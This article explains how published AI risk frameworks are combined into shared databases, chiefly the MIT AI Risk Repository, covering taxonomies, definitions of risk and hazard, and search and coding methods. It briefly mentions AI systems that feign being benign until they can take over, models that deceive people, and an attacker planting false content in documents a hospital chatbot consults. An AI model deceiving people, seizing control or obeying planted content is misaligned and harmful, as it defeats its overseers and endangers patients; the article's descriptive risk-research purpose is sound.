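# Combining published AI risk frameworks: reviews, shared databases and causal classification

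## What AI risk frameworks are and why people combine them

An AI risk framework is a published document that proposes a structured list or classification of the risks of artificial intelligence. A typical framework names several broad areas of concern, such as discrimination or malicious use, splits each into narrower risks and describes them with examples. The framework includes a taxonomy, which is the set of defined categories for sorting the risks, along with the definitions and the reasons for dividing the subject that way. Authors disagree about what counts as a risk.

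A "framework" can also be guidance on how an organisation should manage risk. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) sets out practices for identifying, analysing and mitigating the risks of general-purpose models. Researchers who compile lists of risks tend to exclude such guidance because it aims to describe how to look for risks rather than to classify them.

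Most frameworks are recent. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 74 documents, all but five published after 2020. Of these, 25 are peer-reviewed articles, 26 are preprints (papers posted before peer review), and the rest are conference papers and reports. The most cited documents come from company laboratories such as DeepMind and ByteDance Research, universities in China, Europe, Australia and elsewhere, and non-profit groups such as the Center for AI Safety. Twenty-seven of the documents do not explicitly state what type of AI they cover.

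People write AI risk frameworks for particular purposes, and those purposes shape what the frameworks include. Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* that many general-purpose taxonomies grew out of the need to label reports of AI incidents. IBM wanted a shared vocabulary for companies considering deploying AI. The audit firm Eticas needed categories that an auditor could test, so *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) leaves out copyright and patent questions, which an audit of a system cannot measure. A lawyer who read that taxonomy as a complete list of risks would miss a large area of litigation.

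### Two ways to divide the same risks

Two much-cited frameworks divide AI risks quite differently. *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), written at DeepMind, sorts risks by kind of harm. It describes 21 risks in six areas: discrimination, hate speech and exclusion; information hazards; misinformation; malicious uses; harms from human-computer interaction; and environmental and socioeconomic harms. It was meant to help researchers discuss the problems, inform public debate and support decisions in organisations that build language models.

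*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) instead classifies systems by how they became dangerous. It considers whether the dangerous property appeared before or after deployment, and whether the cause was someone's deliberate act, a mistake, the environment, or a change the system made to itself. The two stages and four causes form a grid of eight pathways.

Weidinger and colleagues list fraud, illegitimate surveillance and the use of a language model to write fake news for political gain as separate risks under malicious uses, one of their six harm areas. Yampolskiy's grid puts all three in one cell, for deliberate acts after deployment. The grid makes finer distinctions elsewhere, separating a programmer who sabotages a system during development from a hacker who corrupts it after release. It also has a cell for a cosmic ray that flips a bit in the hardware, which has no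 obvious place in any of the six harm areas.

Frameworks classify swearing differently. Weidinger and colleagues group profanity with hate speech. Yampolskiy places the bad language that IBM's Watson system picked up from poor data under systems that become dangerous independently after deployment, a category that also includes machines that pretend to be benign until they can take over. He acknowledges that most problems fit several of his categories and says he placed each where it was most likely to occur.

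Both schemes are defensible. The harm areas are more useful to a charity that wants to know who gets hurt, while the grid is more useful to an engineer deciding at what stage to place a safeguard. Galdon Clavell and colleagues compared 18 frameworks and standards and found four ways of organising risks: by what can go wrong, by the stage of development at which the risk surfaces, by its source, and by the ethical principle at stake. They conclude that no single taxonomy serves all uses.

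### The jingle-jangle problem

Different dividing lines matter more because people also use words in different ways. Slattery and colleagues describe this problem with two terms from psychology, the jingle fallacy (one name for different things) and the jangle fallacy (different names for one thing).

"Privacy" is their example of a jingle. One framework uses the word for a model's ability to leak sensitive information from its training data, and another uses it for freedom from government surveillance. Leaks can be unintentional. Weidinger and colleagues recount that GPT-2, an early language model, output phone numbers and email addresses from web pages in its training data without any malicious prompting. Developers can reduce that risk by removing personal data from the training set. This does not prevent surveillance, which a state carries out deliberately and may well conduct with a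 model that leaks nothing.

Weidinger and colleagues put privacy leaks under information hazards and surveillance under malicious uses. *Mapping the Ethics of Generative AI* (Hagendorff, 2024) groups both under privacy. Counting the frameworks that mention privacy would therefore combine two different problems and overstate how much the frameworks agree. Hagendorff notes that authors also use "transparency" in two senses, some for the technical explanation of how a model works and others for openness by the company that built it.

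Jangles, where one problem has several names, are easier to spot than jingles but harder to settle. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025), which describes IBM's taxonomy, uses "hallucination" for false or unfounded output. It links the term to "confabulation", used by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and to "overreliance", an item on a list by the security organisation OWASP. Confabulation is plainly the same problem. Overreliance seems to be a different but related one, because it concerns what users do with a model's output, and a person can rely too heavily on a system that seldom errs. Bagehorn and colleagues call these items "related risks", which is suitably cautious. Treating all three as synonyms would create a jingle, where one name covers different problems.

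Galdon Clavell and colleagues try to handle this by grading each match. They trace one risk, the leakage of personal data, through seven outside frameworks. They count "revealing personal information in output", from IBM's atlas, as an exact match, NIST's broader heading "Data Privacy" as a close match, and an article of the EU AI Act on confidentiality attacks as a narrow match. The grading helps, but it rests on judgement. Elsewhere in the paper, they decline to equate a risk with a process control because they consider a harm and an activity different kinds of thing. Yet they score a control that instructs companies to prevent such leakage as an exact match for the leakage itself.

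### How a synthesis works, and who has made one

Partial lists and unstable words are the main reasons for combining frameworks. The most systematic way to do it is a meta-review: a systematic review, with stated rules for search and selection, whose raw material is existing frameworks and reviews. The reviewers copy each risk category or subcategory out of its source and store it as a row in a database. Such a row is an entry. "Compromising privacy by leaking sensitive information", from Weidinger and colleagues, is one. Coding comes next, which means assigning each entry to categories by written rules. (Researchers code incidents and whole documents in the same way.)

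Once reviewers have coded the entries, they can calculate coverage, the share of a taxonomy's categories that a given framework, law or benchmark addresses. Slattery and colleagues use a taxonomy with 24 subdomains. The average framework in their collection covers eight of them, or one third, while the narrowest covers one and the broadest covers 20. A company that used a single framework as its checklist would probably miss most of the subjects that other authors list. A taxonomy with different categories would give different coverage figures.

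Few people had attempted this on a large scale before. Slattery and colleagues single out only two earlier systematic reviews, each limited to one kind of system. McLean and colleagues' 2023 review covers the risks of artificial general intelligence, AI that can do the broad range of intellectual tasks people can. Hagendorff's covers generative AI, systems that produce text, images and other media. He coded 179 documents, extracted 378 ethical issues in 19 topics, and ranked the topics by how often the literature raises them.

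Other teams combined material of a different sort or for a narrower purpose:

- Zeng and colleagues worked from rules instead of research papers. Their *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) merges eight government policies and 16 company policies into 314 risk categories, which *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) then uses as the basis of a safety test for models.
- Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, compiled a catalogue for people who write technical standards. It lists ways to manage risks as well as the sources of risk, and the authors placed it in the public domain so that anyone can paste its text into a standard.
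- IBM's AI Risk Atlas draws on earlier research, real cases and expert opinion. It groups risks by where they originate, for instance in a model's input or its output, and comes with open-source software for linking them to other taxonomies.

The largest of these efforts is the MIT AI Risk Repository, which Slattery and colleagues described in the journal *Patterns* in March 2026. It holds 1,725 entries from 74 documents, including Hagendorff's and McLean's reviews. Every entry can be coded under two taxonomies, so users can divide risks both by cause and by domain. The Causal Taxonomy, adapted from Yampolskiy's grid, records who or what causes a risk, whether anyone intends it and when it arises. The Domain Taxonomy, developed from the harm areas of Weidinger and colleagues, has seven domains. *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, introduces the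 public version, which links each entry to its source document and provides quotations and page numbers so readers can check the original wording.

Both headline numbers are easy to misread. The 1,725 entries are rows, though Slattery and colleagues at one point call them "distinct risks". The number of different risks must be a good deal smaller, because frameworks overlap heavily, a broad category and its subcategories can each have a row, and Weidinger's group alone supplied three related documents. Nobody has counted the different risks. Other papers now cite 74 as the number of AI risk frameworks in existence. Golpayegani and colleagues and Galdon Clavell and colleagues both write "at least 74", and the "at least" matters because the collection leaves out documents in languages other than English and those on a single sector or a single category of risk. Two of the 74 yielded no entries.

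### Three tests for a synthesis

A combined list is not automatically better than its source lists. Checking whether it is complete, consistently coded and useful for decisions can help readers judge it.

A synthesis is complete if it has a place for every risk that matters to its subject. Its makers cannot find missing categories by looking only at the ones they have, so they need to compare them with an outside list. Galdon Clavell and colleagues checked their taxonomy against NIST's twelve risk areas for generative AI and found that it covered seven directly and four partially, but did not cover intellectual property. The chief advantage of a meta-review is that it makes this kind of comparison many times. However, it can only gather risks that someone has already written down. Gipiškis and colleagues designed their catalogue as a checklist and warn that neither it nor anything derived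 from it is exhaustive.

Coding is consistent when two people who apply the same rules to the same entry choose the same category. Researchers call this agreement inter-rater reliability. Every percentage that a synthesis reports depends on it, because a figure such as the share of risks that AI systems cause reflects how coders read the descriptions. The MIT repository is weaker on consistency than on completeness. A single reviewer coded each entry and consulted the team where that seemed necessary, and Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether outsiders would choose the same codes. Some syntheses avoid this problem because they have a more limited aim. Gipiškis and colleagues say that their headings overlap and are only a search aid, not a taxonomy, which makes the catalogue easy to browse but unsuitable for counting.

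Usefulness is the hardest of the three to show. Galdon Clavell and colleagues argue that almost all taxonomies only list risks, and that a taxonomy nobody can turn into a test is just a glossary. They illustrate the missing steps with published results for an early version of GPT-4. The model disclosed personal data from its prompt in 0% of trials when the tester gave no example of disclosure, in 51% after one example and in 84% after three. An auditor can turn those figures into a severity score and a grade, and a company can act on the grade. The criticism comes from a firm that sells audits and keeps most of its scoring rules private, so it has an interest in finding lists of risks inadequate. But it is true that a manager can't tell from an entry such as "leakage of personal data" whether their own system leaks it.

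Other decisions can be made without a test result. Bagehorn and colleagues report that companies use IBM's atlas to start a conversation in which they go through the risks, decide which apply to a planned use, and record why the others do not. A plain list is enough for that if it is short enough to read. Choosing which risks to spend money on requires some estimate of likelihood and severity, and the MIT repository records neither. Counting how often a risk is mentioned does not provide that estimate. Fairness tops Hagendorff's ranking because authors write about it most, which may or may not match the harm that people suffer.

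## Deciding what counts as a risk, a hazard, a harm or a threat

Reviewers need a rule for what counts as a risk before they can copy risks out of a framework. Risk analysts have never agreed on one. O'Reilly's *The Words of Risk Analysis* quotes a speech by the risk researcher Stan Kaplan, who recalled that the newly founded Society for Risk Analysis set up a committee to define "risk". The committee gave up after four years and suggested that each author define the word in their own way, provided they explain their definition clearly. The society's later glossary (Society for Risk Analysis, 2018) gives seven definitions of risk, because its committee thought it was unrealistic to expect agreement on a single set of terms.

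### What the main traditions mean by these words

The glossary first defines risk as "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence". Its other definitions include uncertainty, severity or deviation from a planned value. The glossary separates these definitions from measures of risk, such as the expected number of deaths in a year, and states that no such measure is the risk itself. A risk source is anything that could, alone or in combination, lead to specified consequences. A hazard is a risk source whose possible consequences involve harm, and harm is physical or psychological injury or damage. By these definitions, a frayed cable is a hazard, an electric shock is a harm, and the risk is the possibility of the shock.

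Safety engineers use similar terms but include probability and severity when they define risk. Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2023), in *AI Hazard Management*, summarise ISO/IEC Guide 51, which is written for people who draft safety standards. The guide defines a hazard as a potential source of harm and ties risk to the probability and severity associated with a hazard. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act similarly defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The article defines 68 terms, but not hazard, harm or threat.

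ISO 31000, a general standard for managing risk in organisations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, including welcome effects. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of a framework that the agency is now revising, adapts this definition by combining an event's probability with the size of its consequences, which can be positive, negative or both. On a literal reading, a risk analysis would include both the chance that a chatbot saves nurses an hour a day and the chance that it hurts a patient.

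The OECD paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) calls an event an AI incident if an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm, and an AI hazard if it could plausibly lead to harm. Hazards include near misses, AI-related risks that could lead to incidents, and elements of a system's design, training and operating context. The term "hazard" therefore covers an event, a possibility and a flaw in the training data, which the Society for Risk Analysis treats separately. The OECD also counts a broader range of harms, including copyright infringement and damage to a company's reputation. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) uses both definitions in a proposed international reporting scheme.

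Computer security starts from an attacker. CIPedia, an online glossary on protecting critical infrastructure, quotes a United Nations vehicle regulation that defines risk as the potential that a threat will exploit a vehicle's vulnerabilities and cause harm. The threat is whoever or whatever might do the damage, and the vulnerability is the weakness that lets them. Some official definitions of threat are broader, such as the one in the US Department of Homeland Security's lexicon (reproduced in FEMA's *Definitions*), which includes natural occurrences. CIPedia's *Hazard* entry suggests that hazard and threat may not need separate definitions. The distinction is useful, though, because an attacker, unlike a frayed cable, can change tactics after a repair.

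### A hospital accident in each vocabulary

Suppose a hospital gives its nurses a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. The developer trained it on data that included few children. A nurse asks for a child's dose, the chatbot gives the adult dose, the nurse administers it without checking, and the child is seriously injured.

| Vocabulary | Too little data on children | Wrong dose on the screen | The injury | What "risk" refers to |
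|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society for Risk Analysis | Risk source and hazard | Event | Harm | The possibility of such an accident |
| ISO/IEC Guide 51 | Hazard | Arguably also a hazard | Harm | Probability and severity associated with the hazard |
| ISO 31000 | No term in its definition of risk | No term in its definition of risk | An effect on the objective of safe treatment | The effect of uncertainty on that objective |
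| NIST | No special term | Event | Negative impact, or harm | The event's probability and the size of its consequences |
| EU AI Act, Article 3 | No term | Malfunction, and a serious incident once it leads to the injury | Serious harm to health | Probability and severity of harm |
| OECD | AI hazard | Part of a serious AI incident | Harm | A kind of AI hazard |
| Computer security | A vulnerability only if someone can exploit it | No attack, so no threat | Harm | The potential that a threat exploits a vulnerability |

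The definitions differ more if a pharmacist notices the dose in time. Under the Society for Risk Analysis definitions, the hazard and the event stay the same, and only the harm is missing. Under the OECD definitions, the episode is now a hazard instead of an incident. Under the EU AI Act, it is no longer a serious incident, because that term requires a harmful result.

A mild injury also falls short of the Act's threshold. In draft guidelines, the European Commission (2025) notes that the Act does not define "incident" on its own or require anyone to report incidents that are not serious. Suppose the chatbot gives ten wrong doses. One causes a serious injury, three cause mild injuries, and the pharmacist catches the other six. A register of serious incidents would list one case, a register of OECD incidents would list four, and a register that also accepted hazards would list all ten.

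The security vocabulary is most useful if someone planted the false dose in a document that the chatbot consults. That person is the threat, and the chatbot's acceptance of unchecked documents is the vulnerability. A draft taxonomy from NIST (2026) sorts attacks on AI by the stage of the system's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The original accident has no obvious place in this taxonomy because it has no attacker, although the child's injury may be identical.

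### What the MIT repository lets in

For the MIT repository, Slattery and colleagues chose the broadest available wording, the glossary's first definition, and applied it to anything unfortunate that might result from developing or deploying AI. The definition doesn't require a probability, a severity or an identified victim. It covers every part of the hospital story, because training on unsuitable data, showing a wrong dose and injuring a child are all unfortunate occurrences.

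Slattery and colleagues discarded 87 entries that did not fit their definition, about 5% of the total, although their headline figure of 1,725 entries still includes them. Their example is "Governance - Regulation", an entry whose source does not explain how regulation itself is a risk. An entry about regulation failing to keep pace with AI would have fitted their subdomain for governance failure. The definition therefore excludes bare topics but does not separate causes from effects.

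As a result, the Domain Taxonomy mixes different kinds of thing. Slattery and colleagues describe it at one point as capturing "consequent harms" and elsewhere as a classification of hazards and harms. The second description is more accurate, though still generous:

- Competitive dynamics is a cause. Developers race each other, which makes them more likely to release unsafe systems.
- Lack of transparency is a property of a system. It can lead to mistrust or leave errors uncorrected.
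- Dangerous capabilities are things a system can do, such as deceiving people or helping to develop weapons. Whether they cause harm depends on who uses them, or on how the system behaves.
- Environmental harm is an outcome.

The security subdomain even puts vulnerabilities and attacks under one heading.

The hospital accident could go in at least four subdomains, because it involves unequal performance across groups (the chatbot does worse for children), false information, overreliance by the nurse and a lack of capability. These are causes of the injury, and none of the 24 subdomains is for accidental bodily injury itself. The description of false information mentions physical harm as something that can happen to people who act on false beliefs.

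### How one accident becomes several entries

One framework might list unrepresentative data, wrong medical advice, overreliance by staff and injury to patients as four risks, while another has the single item "patients may come to harm through wrong advice". Both cover the same kind of accident, but a reviewer who copies each item as written will create five rows.

This double counting affects coverage scores as well as the total. If the first framework's entries fall in four different subdomains, it covers four out of 24, or 17%, while the second covers one, or 4%. That gap partly reflects how finely each author divided the story. Double counting also changes the statistics on causes, because a reviewer would probably attribute the unrepresentative data to people before deployment and the wrong advice to an AI system after it. Anyone who later estimated the injuries associated with each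 row and added them up would count the same children several times.

Slattery and colleagues place each entry only in its most relevant subdomain, even if it relates to several. This keeps an entry from being counted twice, but it doesn't show when two entries describe a cause and its effect. They acknowledge that their repository does not capture interactions between risks.

Merging the rows would create a different error, because unrepresentative data can also lead to missed diagnoses, and overreliance can hurt patients even when the data are sound. The relationship between causes and effects may be many-to-many, so the rows need links between them.

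### The case for strict separation

Safety engineers have long kept separate lists of causes. Failure mode and effects analysis examines the ways a system could fail. Preliminary hazard analysis starts from a list of significant hazards associated with a design, such as the list for machines in the EU's machinery directive. Schnitzer and colleagues want the same for AI. They define AI hazards as the underlying causes of a system's failure to do what its designers intended, and manage them separately from the risks that follow.

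Schnitzer and colleagues base their argument on who can fix which problem. Standard object-detection models, of the kind a self-driving car might use, detect light-skinned pedestrians better than dark-skinned ones. They call this unequal detection a risk and look for the hazards that cause it. Bias may have entered the training data during collection or preparation. The developers may also have chosen a training objective or performance measure that ignores differences between groups. Each cause needs a different repair at a different time. An entry that reads "discrimination against pedestrians" identifies the victims but not the cause an engineer would need to fix.

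They therefore classify hazards by the stage at which they arise, the kind of method that can treat them, and whether they concern the software or its wider setting. Overfitting, where a model fits its training data too closely, is a technical hazard that developers can measure by comparing results on training and validation data. A poor choice of model is a procedural hazard, so a second person reviews the written reasons for the choice.

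Schnitzer and colleagues tried the method on a system that detects faults in power grids. They set aside discriminatory data bias because the system uses only voltage and current readings. They kept data drift, a change in the inputs over time, because climate and location affect those readings. The trial is limited evidence because the team simulated the process through four hours of interviews and did not measure whether it made the system safer.

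It is also hard to keep causes separate from their effects. Their list of 24 hazards includes "Harming users' data privacy", which is a harm. It has one item for overfitting and underfitting and another for unreliability in unusual cases, although the first can cause the second. An engineer who counted the hazards on this list would still count some causes and their effects as separate hazards.

### Why a review records what authors wrote

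Unlike a hazard analysis, the review by Slattery and colleagues was meant to record what published frameworks contain, so they extracted and coded risks as the authors presented them. To recast an entry such as "lack of transparency" as a harm, a reviewer would have to choose between public mistrust, uncorrected errors and companies that escape responsibility, and the original author may have meant all of them or none. Deleting the entry because it is not a harm would hide a concern that many authors share. Either change would make the database reflect the reviewer's theory of risk more than the literature.

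That is a good reason to preserve the wording, but not to treat every row as a separate risk. A database could keep each author's text and add a column to record whether the entry describes a source, an event or a consequence, with links to related rows. Users could then count consequences alone, or trace an injury back to the points where someone might prevent it. The Causal Taxonomy does not record where an entry sits in the chain from cause to effect.

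The extra column would depend on judgement, and there is some evidence that this judgement is difficult. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) had four raters decide which of the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems address a source of risk specific to AI, and which concern procedures or documents. Agreement was lowest on sources of risk, at 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, compared with 0.73 for documents. One pair of raters reached only 0.46 on sources of risk. All four raters were AI specialists at the same institution, working from a codebook they had refined together on a pilot sample. Coders from different fields, coding loosely worded entries from dozens of frameworks, would probably agree less.

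## Finding and selecting the frameworks

A database of published risks contains only what its makers find and choose to include. Slattery and colleagues wrote their search and selection rules into a protocol and registered it in April 2024 on the Open Science Framework, a public archive of research plans. Registration makes it harder for reviewers to change the rules quietly after seeing which documents would be included.

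### Searching by keyword

On 4 April 2024, Slattery and colleagues searched Scopus, a large index of academic literature, and seven preprint servers in fields from social science to medicine and chemistry. They looked for English-language records with at least one term from each of these groups in the title, abstract or keywords:

- "artificial intelligence", "AI", "artificial general intelligence" or "AGI"
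- "framework", "review" or any word beginning with "taxonom"
- "risk", "harm" or "hazard"

The team kept its list of search terms short to limit the number of irrelevant papers. As a result, the search misses abstracts that mention only the "ethical issues" or "social impacts" of AI, although several of the frameworks the team collected describe risks in those words. The jangle problem therefore affects the search as well as the coding. The team also names "overview" as a search term, but the published search string does not contain it.

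### How the software ranked the records

The keyword search returned 13,171 records. Two of the researchers screened the titles and abstracts, after a trial in which they judged the same 23 records separately and agreed on 21. To avoid reading everything, they used ASReview, a free active learning program. Its model learns from the reviewers' decisions and moves the records most likely to be relevant to the top of the list.

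*TiAb Review Plugin* (2026) describes a browser tool that reimplements ASReview's default method. A reviewer first labels a few records as relevant or irrelevant. A model trained on those labels then lists the remaining records from most to least likely to be relevant. After every new decision, the model retrains and reorders the list. A reviewer who works from the top should find most of the relevant records early.

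The default model works with words, not meanings. It gives each word in a record a weight known as TF-IDF, which in its basic form is

weight = (times the word occurs in the record) × log(total records ÷ records containing the word)

A word that appears in nearly every record, as "intelligence" might in this search, gets a weight close to zero. A rarer word such as "taxonomy" gets a higher weight. A naive Bayes classifier then treats each word as separate evidence. If "taxonomy" occurs in 40% of relevant records and 4% of irrelevant ones, then in a simplified version of the calculation, finding the word in an abstract multiplies the odds that the record is relevant by ten.

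The model needs some labelled records to start from, so each screener labelled a random 1% of the search results, 264 records in all. This follows *The SAFE procedure*, a guide to screening with active learning that Boetje and van de Schoot (2024) developed with advice from 26 specialists. They advise against training the model on well-known papers, because experts asked to name such papers may favour their colleagues' work.

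### When to stop reading

Active learning saves time only if reviewers stop before the end of the list, and they cannot know how many relevant records are left. Under SAFE, they stop once they have met four conditions:

1. They have found all the key papers, a set of important documents chosen in advance.
2. They have screened at least twice as many records as they expect to be relevant. The estimate comes from the random sample. If 2 out of 132 sampled records were relevant, for instance, 13,171 records should contain about 200, and the reviewers would have to screen at least 400.
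3. They have screened at least 10% of all the records, which here means about 1,317.
4. The last 50 records they screened were all irrelevant.

These numbers are rules of thumb. The specialists considered a minimum percentage combined with 50 irrelevant records in a row "safe and reasonable", but Boetje and van de Schoot stress that their cut-offs are only examples. They had not compared the procedure with other ways of deciding when to stop.

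Slattery and colleagues met every condition except the one about key papers. Their four key papers were the reviews by McLean and colleagues and by Weidinger and colleagues, and the papers by Critch and Russell and by Steimers and Schneider. Three had come up during screening, but the model had ranked the remaining one several thousand places further down. The team blames a bug in the model. The cause could also have been an ordinary weakness of word counting, since Boetje and van de Schoot warn that simple models can miss relevant abstracts with ambiguous wording.

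SAFE calls for a change of model at this point anyway. The team switched to a neural network that used sBERT, which represents text by its meaning, so two abstracts can count as similar without sharing many words. They trained the new model on the labels the screeners had already supplied, and both screeners found the missing paper within the model's first two suggestions. The screeners continued until they had seen another 50 irrelevant records in a row. Finally, they went back through records they had rejected, starting with those most likely to be mistakes. SAFE suggests that an independent screener do this last check, but the same two people did it.

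The team would have stopped too early if it had not also required finding the four key papers, because the other three conditions were met while one of those papers was still far down the unread list. Once the new model had found that paper, the team had no known missing paper left to test the model with, and the model could have overlooked others.

A statistical rule would have given more information than the SAFE conditions, which don't estimate what share of the relevant records reviewers have found. *TiAb Review Plugin* offers a test, devised by Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, of whether reviewers have reached a target share, such as 99%, with a stated level of confidence, such as 95%. Boetje and van de Schoot avoided statistical rules because they wanted a procedure non-specialists could use. They also point out that people who screen by hand typically miss about 10% of relevant records,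 so reading all 13,171 abstracts would not have guaranteed a complete collection either.

### Where the 74 documents came from

Besides running a keyword search, Slattery and colleagues checked the reference lists of the documents they had accepted and looked up later works that cited them. They sent their preliminary list to the people who wrote those documents and to other experts, and asked what was missing. They kept taking suggestions after finishing the first version of the repository.

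| Route | Candidates | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search, April 2024 | 13,171 | 21 |
| Citation searching and first expert consultation | 4,192 | 22 (13 from citations, 9 from experts) |
| Later suggestions, May 2024 to December 2025 | 122 | 31 |

The first two routes produced 17,288 unique records. The team screened 7,945 of them, read 91 documents in full and accepted 43. One person read the full texts. A second checked only about nine of them, a tenth of the total, and agreed every time.

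The team excluded the remaining 9,343 records without looking at them, because the stopping rules indicated that further screening would find little. Those records probably all came from the keyword search, since the team used ASReview only on those results. If so, the screeners looked at roughly 3,800 of the 13,171 keyword results, or 29%.

The keyword search is the most systematic part of the method, but it supplied only 21 of the 74 documents, while suggestions supplied 40. The team was right to ask for suggestions, since the keyword search had clearly missed many relevant documents. But people recommend work they know, and the bias that Boetje and van de Schoot describe in experts' choice of key papers probably applies here too. A framework by someone outside the recommenders' networks had less chance of being included. Relying on suggestions also makes the selection harder to reproduce,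 because another team could get much the same results only from the keyword search.

The acceptance rate has also fallen. Slattery and colleagues accepted 22 of the 44 documents suggested up to March 2025, but only nine of the 78 suggested between then and December. This may be because the collection already included the best-known frameworks.

### What the selection rules leave out

Slattery and colleagues included only documents whose main purpose was to propose a structured classification of AI risks that applies across places and industries. They rejected documents that only discuss other people's frameworks, because they wanted to extract each risk from its original source. They also left out book chapters, theses and commentaries, because pilot searches had suggested that these would add many records to screen and few relevant ones. Those choices seem fairly harmless, but other exclusions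 affect what readers can conclude from the database.

The team left out non-English documents because it lacked the resources to find and translate them. The December 2024 update did add a Chinese framework, the AI Safety Governance Framework from a national standards committee. But the rule excludes untranslated frameworks, and nobody knows how many there are because the search covered only English.

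The repository excludes frameworks written for a single sector, such as medicine, banking or schools. A hospital that consults it will therefore find general entries about false information and overreliance, but not the more specific lists that medical researchers have written for their field.

Slattery and colleagues rejected documents about only one category of risk, such as different types of unfair decision-making. They report that AI welfare, the question of how to treat AI systems that might be sentient, appears in 3% of the frameworks, and suggest that future taxonomies may need to cover such topics better. A paper devoted entirely to AI welfare would not have qualified, so the 3% measures how often general frameworks mention the subject and is weak evidence of how much researchers have written about it.

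The repository's rules exclude documents that discuss sources of risk only in abstract terms and documents about how to assess risks. Its statistics on causes therefore come from documents chosen because they list risks, and omit some that were written to explain where risks come from.

Slattery and colleagues added the exclusions for single risks and for sources and assessment processes after registering the protocol, to keep only the most relevant documents. They disclosed the change, and the rule on single risks is easy to defend, because specialist papers on a popular subject such as fairness could have crowded out the rest. Still, registration is supposed to discourage late changes, and these affected the selection: a focus on single risks and a focus on assessment processes are both among the reasons given for rejecting documents at the full-text stage.

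Applying the rules takes judgement. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024) lists two added frameworks, one on harm to nonhuman animals and one on malicious uses of generative AI. A strict reader might say that each covers a single category of risk. A later addition, from Shanghai AI Lab and the consultancy Concordia AI, is a six-stage guide to managing risk, which presumably qualified because one stage sorts risks into four types. The initiative keeps a public record of what it has included and excluded, so outsiders can check these decisions.

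### How other reviews searched

Two earlier reviews used different rules. McLean, Read and colleagues, in *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence*, considered only peer-reviewed literature and followed PRISMA, a standard set of guidelines for reporting systematic reviews. Their final 16 articles included philosophical discussions and modelling studies as well as assessments of existing frameworks.

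Peer review is a reasonable quality filter, but it would have removed much of the MIT collection, in which 41 of the 74 documents are preprints or reports. The most cited document in the first version was an earlier preprint on language models by Weidinger and colleagues, which had 644 citations by May 2024. Influential work in this field often appears first as a preprint or a company report, so a rule like McLean's selects a smaller and probably older set of documents.

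Hagendorff covered only generative AI, but he collected writing on its ethics in general instead of looking only for classifications. His scoping review, a type of review that maps the range of a literature, included 179 documents, more than twice as many as the MIT repository has for all kinds of AI. His method can pick up a concern from a paper that contains no list of risks. His counts reflect how often writers on generative AI raise an issue, whereas counts from the MIT repository reflect how often frameworks give it a category of its own.

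### Keeping the database current

Slattery and colleagues call the repository a living database because they add frameworks after publication. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) gives the history of the repository's four versions. The figures for entries added after version 1 are approximate.

| Version | Documents added | Total documents | Entries added | Entries per added document |
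|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, August 2024 | 43 | 43 | 777 | 18 |
| 2, December 2024 | 13 | 56 | 300 | 23 |
| 3, April 2025 | 9 | 65 | 600 | 67 |
| 4, December 2025 | 9 | 74 | 200 | 22 |

The number of entries more than doubled, from 777 to 1,725. Nine unusually detailed documents account for most of the growth in 2025, but the count also depends on how much of each framework's detail the team copies. Version 2 gained only about 300 entries from 13 documents. One of those documents, *AIR 2024*, has about 300 categories on its own, so the team cannot have copied them all.

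Anyone can suggest a framework through a form on the website or by email. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, at least one reviewer checks each suggestion against the criteria, and then a single person extracts and codes the risks. For the first version, five people shared the extraction and met regularly to settle disagreements. The newer process takes less work but relies more on one person's judgment.

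All 31 documents added since the first version came from suggestions, so a framework that appeared after the April 2024 keyword search is added only if someone suggests it. Reviewers can repeat the search without starting again, because they can use the labels from an original review to train the model for an update, as Boetje and van de Schoot note.

At the end of 2024, the MIT AI Risk Initiative planned to update the repository every quarter of 2025, but it published two updates that year. Slattery and colleagues now plan to review the repository twice a year, and its upkeep depends on continued funding. Version 4 still appears to be the latest. In August 2026, the initiative's list of publications included no repository update after December 2025, although work on its other databases had continued.

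The MIT AI Risk Initiative's web pages give different sizes for the collection. The repository page gives more than 1,700 risks from 74 frameworks, the home page gives the same number of risks from 65 frameworks, and the *About Us* page gives more than 1,600 risks from more than 65 frameworks and papers. The lower figures match version 3, so they probably predate the last update. Anyone who quotes a total or percentage from the repository should say which version it comes from.

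## Building one set of categories from many frameworks

After the first search, Slattery and colleagues had 777 entries from 43 frameworks, each with its own headings. They sorted the entries using best-fit framework synthesis, a method from health research in which reviewers start with an existing classification and alter it until it fits their material. Inventing new headings would have required comparing hundreds of loosely worded descriptions with one another.

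### Best-fit framework synthesis

Carroll, Booth and Cooper (2011), in *A worked example of "best fit" framework synthesis*, introduced the method in a review of people's views on taking vitamins, aspirin and similar agents to prevent bowel cancer. It has five steps:

1. Choose a published framework on a similar subject. Carroll, Booth and Cooper took a model, from a project in Bolivia, of women's attitudes to vitamin and mineral supplements.
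2. Turn the framework into a list of themes. The Bolivian model gave them 14.
3. Code the evidence against those themes. Their evidence came from 20 studies.
4. Group whatever does not fit, and look for new themes in it.
5. Revise the list. Slattery and colleagues then repeat the coding on fresh entries until the list can hold all the relevant ones.

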